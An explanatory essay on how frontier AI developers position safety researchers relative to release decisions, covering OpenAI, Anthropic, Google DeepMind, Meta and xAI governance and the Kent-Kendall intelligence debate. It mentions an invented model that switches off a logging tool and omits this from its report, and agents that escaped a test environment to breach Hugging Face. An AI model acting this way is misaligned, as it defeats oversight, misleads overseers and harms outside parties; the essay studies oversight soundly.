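# Where AI developers place their safety researchers, and how placement affects decisions

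## What does it mean for safety research to sit inside or apart from decisions?

Companies that build large AI models employ people to find out whether those models could cause serious harm and to look for ways to prevent it. This work is generally called safety research, though companies also call parts of it alignment, preparedness or red-teaming. A safety analyst is anyone whose job is to assess a model's risks for the people who decide what happens to it, whatever their job title. Some analysts sit in the group that trains the model and report to its head. Others work in a separate unit with its own head, and a few belong to outside organisations and have only a desk and a login at the company.

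An analyst's placement consists of their team, their access to information, their part in decisions and their reporting line, which is the chain of managers who set their work and pay and pass findings upward. Placement matters because a finding changes nothing until someone with power over the model hears of it and acts. Analysts far from a decision may hear of it too late or see too little to say anything useful, while those close to it may depend for pay and goodwill on the people whose plans their findings would upset.

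### What safety researchers produce, and what it can change

The most familiar product of safety research is the capability test, in which researchers set a model tasks to measure whether it could, for instance, help a novice make a biological weapon or break into a computer network on its own. Alignment assessments measure whether the model tends to, say, deceive its users or work around limits that people have set for it. In safeguard tests, people try to defeat the filters and refusals meant to stop misuse. Developers gather the results in risk reports and in system cards, the long documents that accompany a new model, such as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview. A safety case goes beyond reporting results. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to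 deploy in a given context.

Safety research can affect whether a developer starts or continues a training run, long before there is anything to sell. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It was still holding back its largest planned run until it had more evidence of alignment. One reason was preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability.

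Internal deployment, the use of a model by the developer's own staff and systems, often comes well before release, and outsiders may not hear of it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* highlights a 24-hour review of the model's alignment that Anthropic required before staff could use it more widely as an agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself. A team that needs a week for a careful test can contribute to such a review only with work it has already begun.

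Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, OpenAI does not release a model whose residual risk (what remains after safeguards) exceeds acceptable levels unless further measures bring the risk down. A model within those levels may be approved for continued development and internal use as well as deployment, so a single assessment can inform several decisions. A finding can also change the form of a release without changing its date. Anthropic (2026) released one new model in two configurations, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, because of the model's powerful capabilities.

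Contracts with customers and governments can raise safety questions, and reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) flagged the industry's turn to military use as an emerging risk. A contract can determine what the customer may do with the model, which safeguards stay on, and whether the developer can observe the use at all. A safety analyst would want to assess each of these terms, but may learn of them only after the contract is signed.

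### Four properties of placement

To call a team "close to the decision" is to run together four things that a company can set separately.

One difference between sitting inside and apart from decisions is what the analyst can see. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, distinguish four kinds of information. Structural information includes policies and organisation charts. Procedural information includes internal reports and the design of controls. Operational information includes staff interviews, incident records and the output of internal tests, and technical information includes evaluations, logs, code and infrastructure. An analyst can use an organisation chart to confirm that a release committee exists, but needs the logs to tell whether the committee saw the right numbers.

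Whether safety research sits inside or apart from decisions also depends on when the analyst gets involved. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities, compares developers' published safety policies and finds that they typically call for tests during training, before deployment and after deployment. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, is a voluntary way of complying with the EU's AI Act. Its signatories run lighter tests at trigger points such as a date, an amount of training compute or a change in who has access, and they must complete a full assessment at least before the model goes on the market. An analyst who joins only for the full assessment starts when the model is already finished and the launch date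 is set.

Safety researchers' powers also differ. They may have the right to advise those who decide, to escalate a finding past a manager to someone more senior or to the board, or to block an activity until someone lifts the block. These rights are formal authority, and actual influence may be larger or smaller. The right to block can be narrow. OpenAI described an alarm system that pages safety, security and research staff when a model seems to have violated a critical security boundary. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. People with that power could halt a training run and still have no say in whether the model goes on sale.

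The fourth property is control over the analyst's pay, budget and promotion. The EU Code, in the Future of Life Institute text, treats it as a sign of a healthy risk culture when staff who assess risk have incentives and enough independence to judge without bias. It also has management bodies oversee the resources those staff get, including people, money, information and computing power. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors, and testers have to compete for the same machines. Whoever allots machine time decides how often a tester can repeat a test, which affects how much the result can prove.

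A safety team can be close to decisions in one respect and far from them in another. For its April 2026 risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic let an internal Stress-Testing Team read the passages it had redacted from the public version, and committed to asking the team whether the redactions were appropriate. In this role, the team had broad access to information and advisory power. A researcher who works beside the engineers training a model may notice odd behaviour on the day it appears, but have no power beyond mentioning it. A consultant hired by the board doesn't depend on the head of research for a bonus, but arrives months later and reads what other people wrote down.

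### The three lines of defence

Banks and many other large firms divide risk work using a scheme called the three lines of defence. Jonas Schuett, a governance researcher in Oxford, worked out what it might look like at an AI developer. His *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) covers the whole scheme, and his *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) argues for internal audit.

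The first line makes the product and manages the risks that come with it. At an AI developer, this line consists of researchers and engineers, and responsibility runs from project leads up to the chief technology or chief scientific officer. The second line advises them and also monitors and challenges their work. Schuett puts the risk management, legal and compliance teams here, with a chief risk officer who reports to the chief executive and to the board's risk committee. The third line is internal audit, a unit outside management that checks the work of the first two lines and reports to the board. Non-executive directors work part-time and get most of their information from executives, so they need an ally inside the company to use their powers. Schuett's examples of these powers include replacing the chief executive and blocking a partnership with the military. Outside auditors and regulators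 are not part of any of the three lines.

Safety research teams fit this scheme badly. Their expertise would suit the second line, but Schuett observed that technical safety, ethics and policy teams rarely think of themselves as responsible for risk management, and he advised companies in general not to assign them that role. His test for legal teams may be a better guide than job titles. He placed a legal team in the first line if it is responsible for compliance and in the second if it only writes opinions. By the same test, researchers who train a model to refuse dangerous requests are first line, because the refusals are part of the product. Researchers who try to break those refusals are second line if they didn't help build them; otherwise they are checking their own work.

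It can be just as hard to tell whether a senior post sits inside or apart from decisions. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety frameworks of twelve developers, meaning each developer's published rules on which risks it tests for, what it does about them and who decides. They could not tell whether Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties included approving training and deployment decisions, was meant to make decisions or to advise on and challenge them.

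The scheme is popular: Schuett cites a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, in which 75 per cent said that their organisation followed it. It is much less clear whether it reduces risk. Schuett found no high-quality study of that, and firms that had adopted the scheme went on to have scandals, which could mean that it fails or that they applied it poorly. Several of the criticisms he collects would also apply to an AI company. Risk staff who work close to the people chasing profit can adopt their appetite for risk. They may lack the skill to challenge a technical claim, and they may see only what the first line chooses to show them without realising it. Where several groups share responsibility for a risk, each can assume that another is handling it.

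Internal audit also has weaknesses. Schuett warns that senior management can capture it, and people in other industries complain that it steps in too late. Lateness could be a serious problem in AI. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate of one major model release roughly every 110 days, so an auditor on a yearly cycle would miss about three launches between visits. Seven of the twelve published frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored zero for internal audit, though a company may do more, or less, than it publishes. The EU Code, by contrast, requires signatories to assign oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. These correspond roughly to the board and the three lines beneath it.

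### An invented example: a finding three weeks before launch

A hypothetical developer is three weeks from launching a new model. A tester gives the model long programming tasks, and in 6 of 200 runs it switches off a logging tool that was slowing it down, then does not mention this in its report. That is 3 per cent, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 6 per cent. The company could fix the behaviour, launch without the programming tools, postpone the launch, or go ahead as planned.

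Suppose the tester reports to the head of research, who has promised the launch date. The tester may *drop* the finding before telling anyone, since the odd behaviour in six runs could come from a fault in the test, and the person who writes the tester's annual review would be annoyed by a false alarm. If the tester speaks up anyway, the head of research asks for a repeat on the newest version of the model. The request is fair, but the machines are busy with launch work, and the queue *delays* the finding by six days. Meanwhile, the engineers adjust the training. They have time for 50 new runs and see the behaviour in none of them.

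Everyone relaxes after 50 clean runs, but they shouldn't. If the adjustment did nothing and the true rate is still 3 per cent, there is about a 22 per cent chance that all 50 runs will be clean (0.97^50 ≈ 0.22). It would take 99 clean runs to bring that chance below 5 per cent. The note on file now reads "seen in an early version, fixed", which softens the finding a good deal, though nobody has lied.

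Next, the head of research condenses the safety results into one page for the launch meeting. Summaries can contain errors even when nobody has a motive to distort them. In June 2026, Anthropic corrected the executive summary of its system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which had listed alignment risk as "low" instead of the "very low" given in the underlying section. That error overstated the assessed risk, but a head of research with a launch to protect would more likely understate it. The page may play down the logging problem in half a line or omit it for lack of space, and the executives then accept a risk they have never heard of.

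One advantage of this structure is that the head of research can order retraining the same afternoon and knows enough to tell a bad test from a bad model. If that person is conscientious, this is probably the quickest way to get a problem fixed.

If the tester instead reports to a risk officer who has a line to the board, the tester logs the finding the same day, with transcripts attached, and has less reason to keep quiet because the risk officer sets the tester's pay. But the tester is no longer on the team that trained the model and needs that team's logs to find the cause. The team is busy and answers slowly, which delays the work. It may also hand over only the logs it considers relevant, leaving the tester with incomplete evidence and weaker conclusions.

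The risk officer has to rank the finding against forty others, some of them about privacy law. An officer without a background in machine learning may take the research group's word that the test was unrealistic, and rating the finding "medium" weakens it further. If the officer nonetheless asks the launch meeting for a two-week postponement and the chief executive refuses, an officer who can only advise can then only go directly to the board. But the officer works with the chief executive every day and cannot go over the chief executive's head every month, so the officer may drop the matter and save a direct appeal for something worse.

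If the officer does write to the board, the risk committee, which meets quarterly, won't discuss the matter until a month after the launch unless the chair calls an emergency session. Even in an emergency session, the directors would hear the officer's account and the head of research's rebuttal, and few of them could judge the technical dispute for themselves.

So a reporting line to the board does not guarantee a different launch decision, and the tester's distance from the training team may have caused a delay of some days. The main difference is that there is a record of the finding's date and rating, and minutes that show who overruled the officer. A year later, an internal auditor can pull the file and ask why a behaviour in 3 per cent of runs was rated "medium". With a reporting line to the head of research instead, the same finding could disappear through a series of individually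 reasonable steps, leaving no file for the auditor.

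## Who advises and who decides at the large AI developers?

Under their published rules, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic make management's final decision on whether a new model's risks are acceptable, though at Anthropic a second officer must agree. OpenAI's chief executive first hears from a staff committee and may ignore its advice, but a board committee can halt a release. Anthropic's board usually learns of the decision afterwards. Google DeepMind uses internal councils, while Meta and xAI have published less about who decides.

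### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, lays out the steps before a release. Its second version, published in April 2025, covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release. It also covers staff-only systems that are a substantial advance in what an AI agent can do, and significant changes to existing models, such as letting customers fine-tune them.

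OpenAI first runs a set of automated tests and compiles the results in a Capabilities Report. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a committee of employees from different parts of the company. SAG judges whether the model has reached a "High" or "Critical" level in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. A High model significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, while a Critical one opens a new route with no ready precedent. Besides the test scores, SAG considers how sound the tests were, and it can ask for deeper research before it decides.

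For a model that reaches the High or Critical level, OpenAI also prepares a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the evidence that the safeguards work, and the residual risk. SAG can then ask for more evidence or recommend release, a more limited release, or stronger safeguards. OpenAI wants these recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

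SAG's recommendations are advisory and go to "OpenAI Leadership", which the framework defines as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. That person makes every final decision, including whether to accept the residual risk and whether to launch. Leadership can also decide without SAG's participation, and OpenAI says the group has no ability to "filibuster".

Leadership appoints SAG's members and its chair, normally for one year, and the chair makes any final decisions the group needs. Of the four properties of placement, SAG does well on information, because it receives both reports, and reasonably well on timing. It has no power to block, and its members depend on the person they advise for their seats. A member who had opposed several launches might not get a second term, and outsiders would probably never find out. When the second version of the framework appeared,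 the newsletter Obsolete reported that Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at OpenAI for five years, chaired the group, but the framework didn't name the group's members. An OpenAI spokesperson told the newsletter that one-year terms balance continuity with fresh perspectives.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the group advisory. If a committee could hold up a launch by not reaching a view, each member would have an unintended veto, and it would be harder to say afterwards who was responsible than it is with one named decision-maker. OpenAI also undertakes to document SAG's decisions and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation. The company should therefore have a record of any overruled recommendation, whereas the logging problem in the invented example could be lost as it was passed along.

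The chief executive also has discretion over how OpenAI responds to other companies. If a rival releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its requirements in that area. It must first confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The framework doesn't require special board approval for such a change.

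### Changes at OpenAI since April 2025

OpenAI wrote the Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, May 2026) to explain how it meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The company called its earlier Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, and the newer document refers to it for details of who decides on deployment. The newer framework adds a requirement that OpenAI write down why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. A reviewer could later check whether any of those conditions had occurred.

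The legal framework also gives a role to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the official provider of the company's most capable models in the EU. Its directors oversee systemic risk there. SAG, the general counsel, the heads of safety systems and preparedness, and others may propose changes to the framework, but the legal department runs the process. Material changes go before the Irish board and the Safety and Security Committee described below. Although the framework lists a head of preparedness, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team in July, which OpenAI disputed.

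In the same month, agents running on OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework. On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity in a post titled *Path to Astra*.

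The order of events matters because the 2025 text has few specifics on Critical models. OpenAI said in it that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. The Not For Private Gain campaign (2026) reviewed the company's governance in September, found no update since April 2025, and argued that OpenAI was improvising its protections for Astra. That seems a fair criticism of the written rules. The protections may still have been good, but SAG had no agreed standard for judging them.

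OpenAI's later blog post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a broader review. The company divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. The post adds that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with SAG and overseen by the board's committee. The word "may" makes this looser than the 2025 framework, which sends the reports on every covered release to SAG. But a blog post doesn't amend the framework, and the wording may just be casual.

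### The board committee that can stop a release

OpenAI formed its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. According to Obsolete, its original members included the chief executive, Sam Altman, and several senior staff, so some members were meant to oversee their own decisions. By September 2024 Altman had left the committee and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, had become chair.

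OpenAI's documents differ on the powers of its Safety and Security Committee (SSC). In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) said that the SSC could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. Two months later, the Preparedness Framework gave the committee visibility into processes and the right to review decisions and demand reports, but only the full board could reverse a decision.

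The committee's position became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, and a nonprofit now called the OpenAI Foundation kept control of it. The attorneys general of Delaware and California allowed the change after securing 20 concessions. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that these would ensure, among other things, that safety would be prioritised. The terms are in a memorandum of understanding with California and a statement of no objection from Delaware, which Not For Private Gain went through point by point.

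Under those terms, the SSC belongs to the nonprofit's board and oversees how the company develops and deploys models. It has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security, and it may require measures to reduce risk, up to halting a release. Its chair cannot sit on the company's board but may observe its meetings. When the company's directors decide a safety or security question, they must consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity, not shareholders' financial interests.

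On paper, the committee's power to stop a deployment gives it a far stronger position than SAG's. Under the Preparedness Framework, the chief executive makes "all final decisions", but these are final only within management. The 2025 text doesn't mention the committee's power because OpenAI wrote the text before the restructuring.

Some evidence suggests that the committee uses its power. Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that the SSC had formally requested a delay twice. He said that its requests for more information before a final review had delayed models on many other occasions, and that it had met no pushback. Sworn testimony from the person best placed to know is stronger evidence than a written policy. But the public doesn't know which models he meant, what the concerns were or how long the delays lasted, so outsiders can't tell whether the committee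 caught serious problems or only asked for more documentation.

The larger doubt is about what information reaches the committee. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although the agreements require the company to provide people and resources. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety researchers, so his testimony is weak evidence of how the nonprofit oversees the company. Still, a committee without its own analysts depends on reports from the managers it oversees, a weakness Schuett described in non-executive directors.

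The two boards also overlap almost entirely. In September 2026 Kolter was the only director who served on the nonprofit's board alone, and OpenAI had until late October to designate a second. OpenAI had not published the contract that gives the committee its approval right or said which decisions count as "safety and security". The campaigners asked OpenAI to disclose whether the committee had reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon. They had opposed the restructuring and read the record with suspicion, but they rated OpenAI compliant, or presumed it compliant, on most of the terms.

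California has since sued both OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation, whose committee is supposed to stop unsafe conduct. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight. No court has tested these allegations. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), a company spokesperson replied that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

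### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic rewrote its safety framework in February 2026, replacing a fairly rigid rule with a judgement about risks and benefits, which makes it more important who decides. Earlier versions committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. In version 3, Anthropic separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends to the whole industry, and says it can't promise to follow the recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

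Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) gives the decision to two people, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). The process centres on a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Internal experts assess the risks and write the draft. Other staff look for weak methods and missing evidence, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The chief executive and the RSO then receive the report with the criticism, and decide whether the assessment is adequate and what should happen to any development or deployment plans that depend on it.

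Sending the criticism along with the report helps guard against the kind of one-page summary in the invented example. An objection should reach the decision-makers, and then the board, even if the report's authors reject it.

Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the RSO was meant to decide or to advise. The current policy makes clear that the RSO decides on Risk Reports jointly with the chief executive. The natural reading is that approval needs both, which would give the RSO a veto, but the policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them. The strength of a veto would also depend on who can replace the RSO, which the policy doesn't regulate either.

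The RSO also proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, oversees how the company carries it out and checks that the work has enough resources. The RSO reviews major contracts and receives reports of possible violations as well. In the three-lines scheme, a second-line officer would challenge the decision and leave the approval to management. Here, the officer who accepts a risk also interprets the rules for accepting it. This makes the RSO harder to ignore than someone who only advises, but it also means that somebody else has to watch the RSO.

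Anthropic staff can report a suspected violation of its Responsible Scaling Policy to an executive who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). If the complaint concerns the RSO's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board gets quarterly updates on these reports. About once a year, an outside party reviews whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

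Colleagues can also act as a check if they can read the evidence. Anthropic's policy requires it to share the unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees. Until July 2026, it had to share the report with everyone who had regular clearance. Anthropic said it changed the rule because some material had become too sensitive to circulate so widely in a growing company. The other cleared staff now get a version with minimal redactions. Two hundred is still a large audience for such a document, though the policy doesn't specify which employees must be included.

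Anthropic doesn't publish a Risk Report with every launch. If it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed, it must publish a separate analysis. For a model in internal use, it has 30 days to do so after determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds, so staff may be using the model before the analysis is out. In the next Risk Report, Anthropic must review such decisions and state whether they still look reasonable.

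### Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust

The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust are above the two officers. Anthropic set up the trust to choose some of its directors, and the trustees hold no financial stake in the company. Once the chief executive and the RSO have approved a Risk Report, they must promptly send both bodies the report, their decision and the internal feedback. The trust also gets regular briefings on training, test results and safeguards. Ordinarily, though, the company can go ahead without either body's agreement.

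The exception applies when a major part of Anthropic's case for proceeding with a risky model is that rivals already impose similar risks, so its own contribution is small. The board and the trust must then both explicitly approve the Risk Report. This kind of argument is the most open to abuse, because every developer can point to the others, so it makes sense not to leave the decision to managers. OpenAI's framework allows a similar argument under stricter substantive conditions, but leaves the decision with leadership.

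In April 2026, with version 3.2 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) also authorised the trust to request an external review of a Risk Report and required the trust's approval for the choice of reviewers. The trust can therefore get a second opinion from outside management, which the public rules don't guarantee to OpenAI's committee. Under Anthropic's policy, the trust can still block a launch only if the case for going ahead rests heavily on rivals' risks. The chief executive and the RSO propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust.

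An earlier change went the other way. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required the board to approve evaluations in advance. The company dropped this requirement in October 2024, saying its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to keep up. That is probably true, and it shows a drawback of placing a decision high up in a company. Directors who meet occasionally can't supervise work that changes every few weeks, so they end up reviewing its conclusions.

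### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's safety framework relies on councils. The February 2025 version of the *Frontier Safety Framework* defines critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards could cause severe harm. When tests show a model getting close to one, staff draw up a response plan for a governance body to review and approve. The framework lists the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council as examples of such bodies. The AGI Safety Council, led by the company's co-founder Shane Legg, specialises in the risks of very advanced AI. The Responsibility and Safety Council reviews research and projects against Google's AI principles.

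At Google DeepMind, a model that has reached a critical level can go on general release only after the appropriate body finds the safety case adequate. In September 2025 the company extended this kind of review to some large-scale internal deployments. Its councils therefore have formal authority that OpenAI's SAG lacks. But the framework lists the councils only as examples, so it doesn't specify which one would decide a given case or what would happen if two disagreed.

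Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, also from February 2025, has research and product teams assess the residual risk, with reviewers from other disciplines as needed, and leaves the release decision to the company's leadership. Meta would withhold a model at its "high" threshold and stop developing one at its "critical" threshold, until safeguards reduced the risk. Under xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, the company intended to appoint individual "risk owners" for areas such as cyberattacks and loss of control. An owner gives outsiders someone to hold responsible, but it matters a great deal whether that person can also stop a launch.

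The table below compares the rules. A board can usually overrule or dismiss a chief executive regardless of what a safety framework contains, so "not set out" means only that the document has no procedure for doing so.

| Developer and rules | Who tests | Who advises | Who accepts residual risk | Who can overrule | What the board or trust sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: framework of April 2025, agreements of October 2025 | Staff; outsiders for some releases | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designee | The board; its safety committee can halt a release | Reports and decisions, on request |
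| Anthropic: policy of July 2026 | Staff; outsiders as appropriate | Internal reviewers, usually some outsiders | Chief executive and RSO jointly | Board and trust must approve if the case rests heavily on rivals' risks | Report, decision and internal criticism, normally after approval |
| Google DeepMind: framework of February 2025 | Staff; outsiders as appropriate | Safety councils | The appropriate governance body | Not set out | Not set out |
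| Meta: framework of February 2025 | Research and product teams | Reviewers from several disciplines | Company leadership | Not set out | Not set out |
| xAI: framework of August 2025 | Staff; some outside review | Not set out | Not set out; risk owners manage each area | Not set out | Not set out |

### Scoring the documents

Comparisons like this one depend on which clauses the reader thinks are important. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues tried to be more systematic by scoring each of the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They published all 780 scores as percentages, each with the passages it was based on, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement, so a company can dispute a specific score.

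The criteria fall under risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. Risk governance, the category about placement, covers how the company makes decisions, who advises and challenges the decision-makers, audit, board oversight, risk culture and transparency. One criterion, for example, is having an executive risk officer. Anthropic got 75 per cent for describing such a post in detail. G42, Cohere and Microsoft each got 25 per cent for mentioning a related role without much description. The other developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, got nothing, so the median was zero.

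Overall scores were low, with a median of 18 per cent. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent and Cohere lowest at 8. The study calculated that a company matching the best practice among its peers on every criterion would score 54 per cent. The gap between this hypothetical company and the median is widest for governance, where it would score 75 per cent against 20. For risk analysis and evaluation, it would score only 39 per cent against a median of 17.

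Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance has a high ceiling because developers can borrow from other industries, whereas nobody yet knows how to do some of the risk analysis. This is plausible, but it may also be because governance commitments are easy to write down. A company can quickly announce a risk officer, but it can't reliably estimate the chance that its model will help someone build a weapon.

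Their complaint about discretionary wording is relevant to who decides. Most of the frameworks use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" at the points where a company might have to pause, and leave it unclear who has the final decision or a veto. OpenAI's rule that leadership can proceed without SAG is clear, though it gives the advisers little power.

The researchers stress that their marks are for documents. The marks record whether a commitment is present, not how good it is, and assigning them involves judgement. A company could write an excellent framework and ignore it, or have careful habits that it never published. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic disclosed two problems that no reader could have learned about from its policy. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities.

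A framework can also leave out the most important power in the company. The SSC's right to halt a release rests on agreements with two attorneys general and on a contract that OpenAI hasn't published. Someone who read only the Preparedness Framework would miss the strongest check on OpenAI's chief executive and wouldn't learn about the two delays that Kolter described.

Some of the marks are also more out of date than others. Anthropic's version 2.2 was in force when the study appeared, and the company has issued five versions since, from 3.0 in February 2026 to 3.4 in July. Its 34 per cent therefore applies to a superseded policy, and the mark for its risk officer to a description that Anthropic has since rewritten. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework still had its April 2025 text in September 2026, although by then the company had a new legal structure and its first Critical model.

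## Why might closeness to a decision help an analyst, and how might it distort the advice?

The published rules at OpenAI and Anthropic cover who may approve a model, but contain much less on whether the people who assess it should work beside the people who build it. American intelligence officers have argued about the same choice since the 1940s, and economists have since worked out parts of it in formal models.

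### Kent and Kendall

Sherman Kent, a Yale historian, spent the Second World War in the research branch of the Office of Strategic Services, the wartime intelligence agency. In 1945 the government moved the branch, about 1,500 people, to the State Department. The department scattered the researchers among its regional bureaus, where they worked directly for the officials who made policy. Kent resigned in mid-1946 and wrote *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy* (1949), partly to argue against that arrangement. Davis, a CIA veteran who had served under Kent, tells the story in *The Kent-Kendall Debate of 1949*.

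Kent thought that good management could fix some of the problems of putting analysts under policy officials, such as bosses who used them as spare operators or buried them in trivial questions. But he saw no remedy for the tendency of analysis to bend towards what the boss wished or feared. By this he mainly meant "slant", the view that an office already holds and that a newcomer picks up without anyone insisting on it, rather than orders from the top.

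Yet Kent also considered it more dangerous for analysts to be too far from policy than too close. Intelligence is useless if officials ignore it, and analysts can't help officials without knowing what they are trying to do. So he proposed keeping analysts administratively separate while using every available means to familiarize analysts and officials with each other's work. Of the four properties of placement, he wanted analysts to be distant from officials in pay and promotion but close to them in information.

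Willmoore Kendall, a political scientist who had briefly run a branch of analysts at the CIA's predecessor, reviewed the book in *The Function of Intelligence* (1949) and thought the compromise far too timid. He argued that Kent's analysts would treat the future as a tape already printed inside a machine and merely read it out to the planners. Kendall wanted analysts to identify what the United States could influence. He saw no value in a forecast that General de Gaulle would take power in six months. He wanted analysts to explain which factors would decide whether and when de Gaulle took power, and how outsiders could affect those factors.

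A safety researcher might report that a model switches off its logging tool in 3 per cent of runs, which is the kind of forecast Kendall disliked. It would be much more useful to say that changing a particular reward before Friday would probably stop it, but only someone who knows what the training team can still change by then could write that.

According to War on the Rocks, an online magazine about security policy, Kent and Kendall defined the postwar argument over American intelligence. Davis doubts that they had much of a debate. Kent thanked Kendall in his preface for reading the manuscript and seems never to have answered Kendall's review. Few people at the time shared Kendall's position.

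Over the next forty years, the CIA's analysts worked at varying distances from policymakers. Under President Eisenhower, the National Security Council met regularly and routinely used the analysts' estimates to prepare decisions. Kennedy worked more informally, and the analysts were often too late to inform his decisions. In the early 1960s the agency also moved from central Washington to suburban Virginia. Davis recalls that over the following two decades analysts became inward-looking and assumed that good work would win attention on its own. By then Kent had grown more wary of contact with policymakers, and he warned a colleague that analysts who went downtown would begin to "serve power rather than truth".

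By contrast, Robert Gates, who ran the CIA's analysis from 1982 to 1986, wanted analysts "down in the trenches" with policymakers, and wanted every assessment to spell out its implications for American policy. Experienced analysts in Davis's training course invoked Kent's name to resist Gates. The history suggests that analysts who keep their distance can lose their audience, but this is one insider's judgement, and the presidents changed as well as the distance. Nixon and Kissinger, for instance, disliked CIA analysis and might have bypassed it wherever the analysts sat.

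Later scholars questioned the focus on distance. Richard Betts, in *Enemies of Intelligence* (2007), compared Kent's model with Gates's and argued that analysis must engage with policymakers' concerns to be useful, which brings some risk of politicisation. Joshua Rovner's *Fixing the Facts* (2011) traced the pressure on intelligence largely to domestic politics. Leaders who have publicly committed themselves to a disputed policy press analysts to support it. If Rovner is right, the pressure on analysts can rise sharply even when their distance from policymakers stays the same. An AI developer's announced launch date is also a public commitment, so it could put similar pressure on safety researchers.

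### What an analyst gains by being close

Closeness might help an analyst because much of what engineers know about an unfinished model isn't written down. They discard versions, abandon training runs and remark over lunch that something looked odd. An analyst on the team hears the remark and can ask to see the run, while one in a separate unit gets a report of what its writer thought worth including.

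Seeing a problem early also makes it easier to fix. If the tester in the invented example had noticed the logging problem in the second week of training, an engineer could have changed the reward and carried on. Three weeks before launch, the same repair could make the company miss a date it has promised to customers. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) gives two everyday examples. Company directors and outside thesis examiners usually have to accept the finished document if they were not involved earlier.

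Closeness may also help an analyst earn trust. Kent thought officials did not naturally trust analysts, and that they doubted both the quality of the work and the analysts' willingness to answer for it. An analyst who has helped a team through several launches has shared some of the risk, and engineers may tell that person things they would never put in a form.

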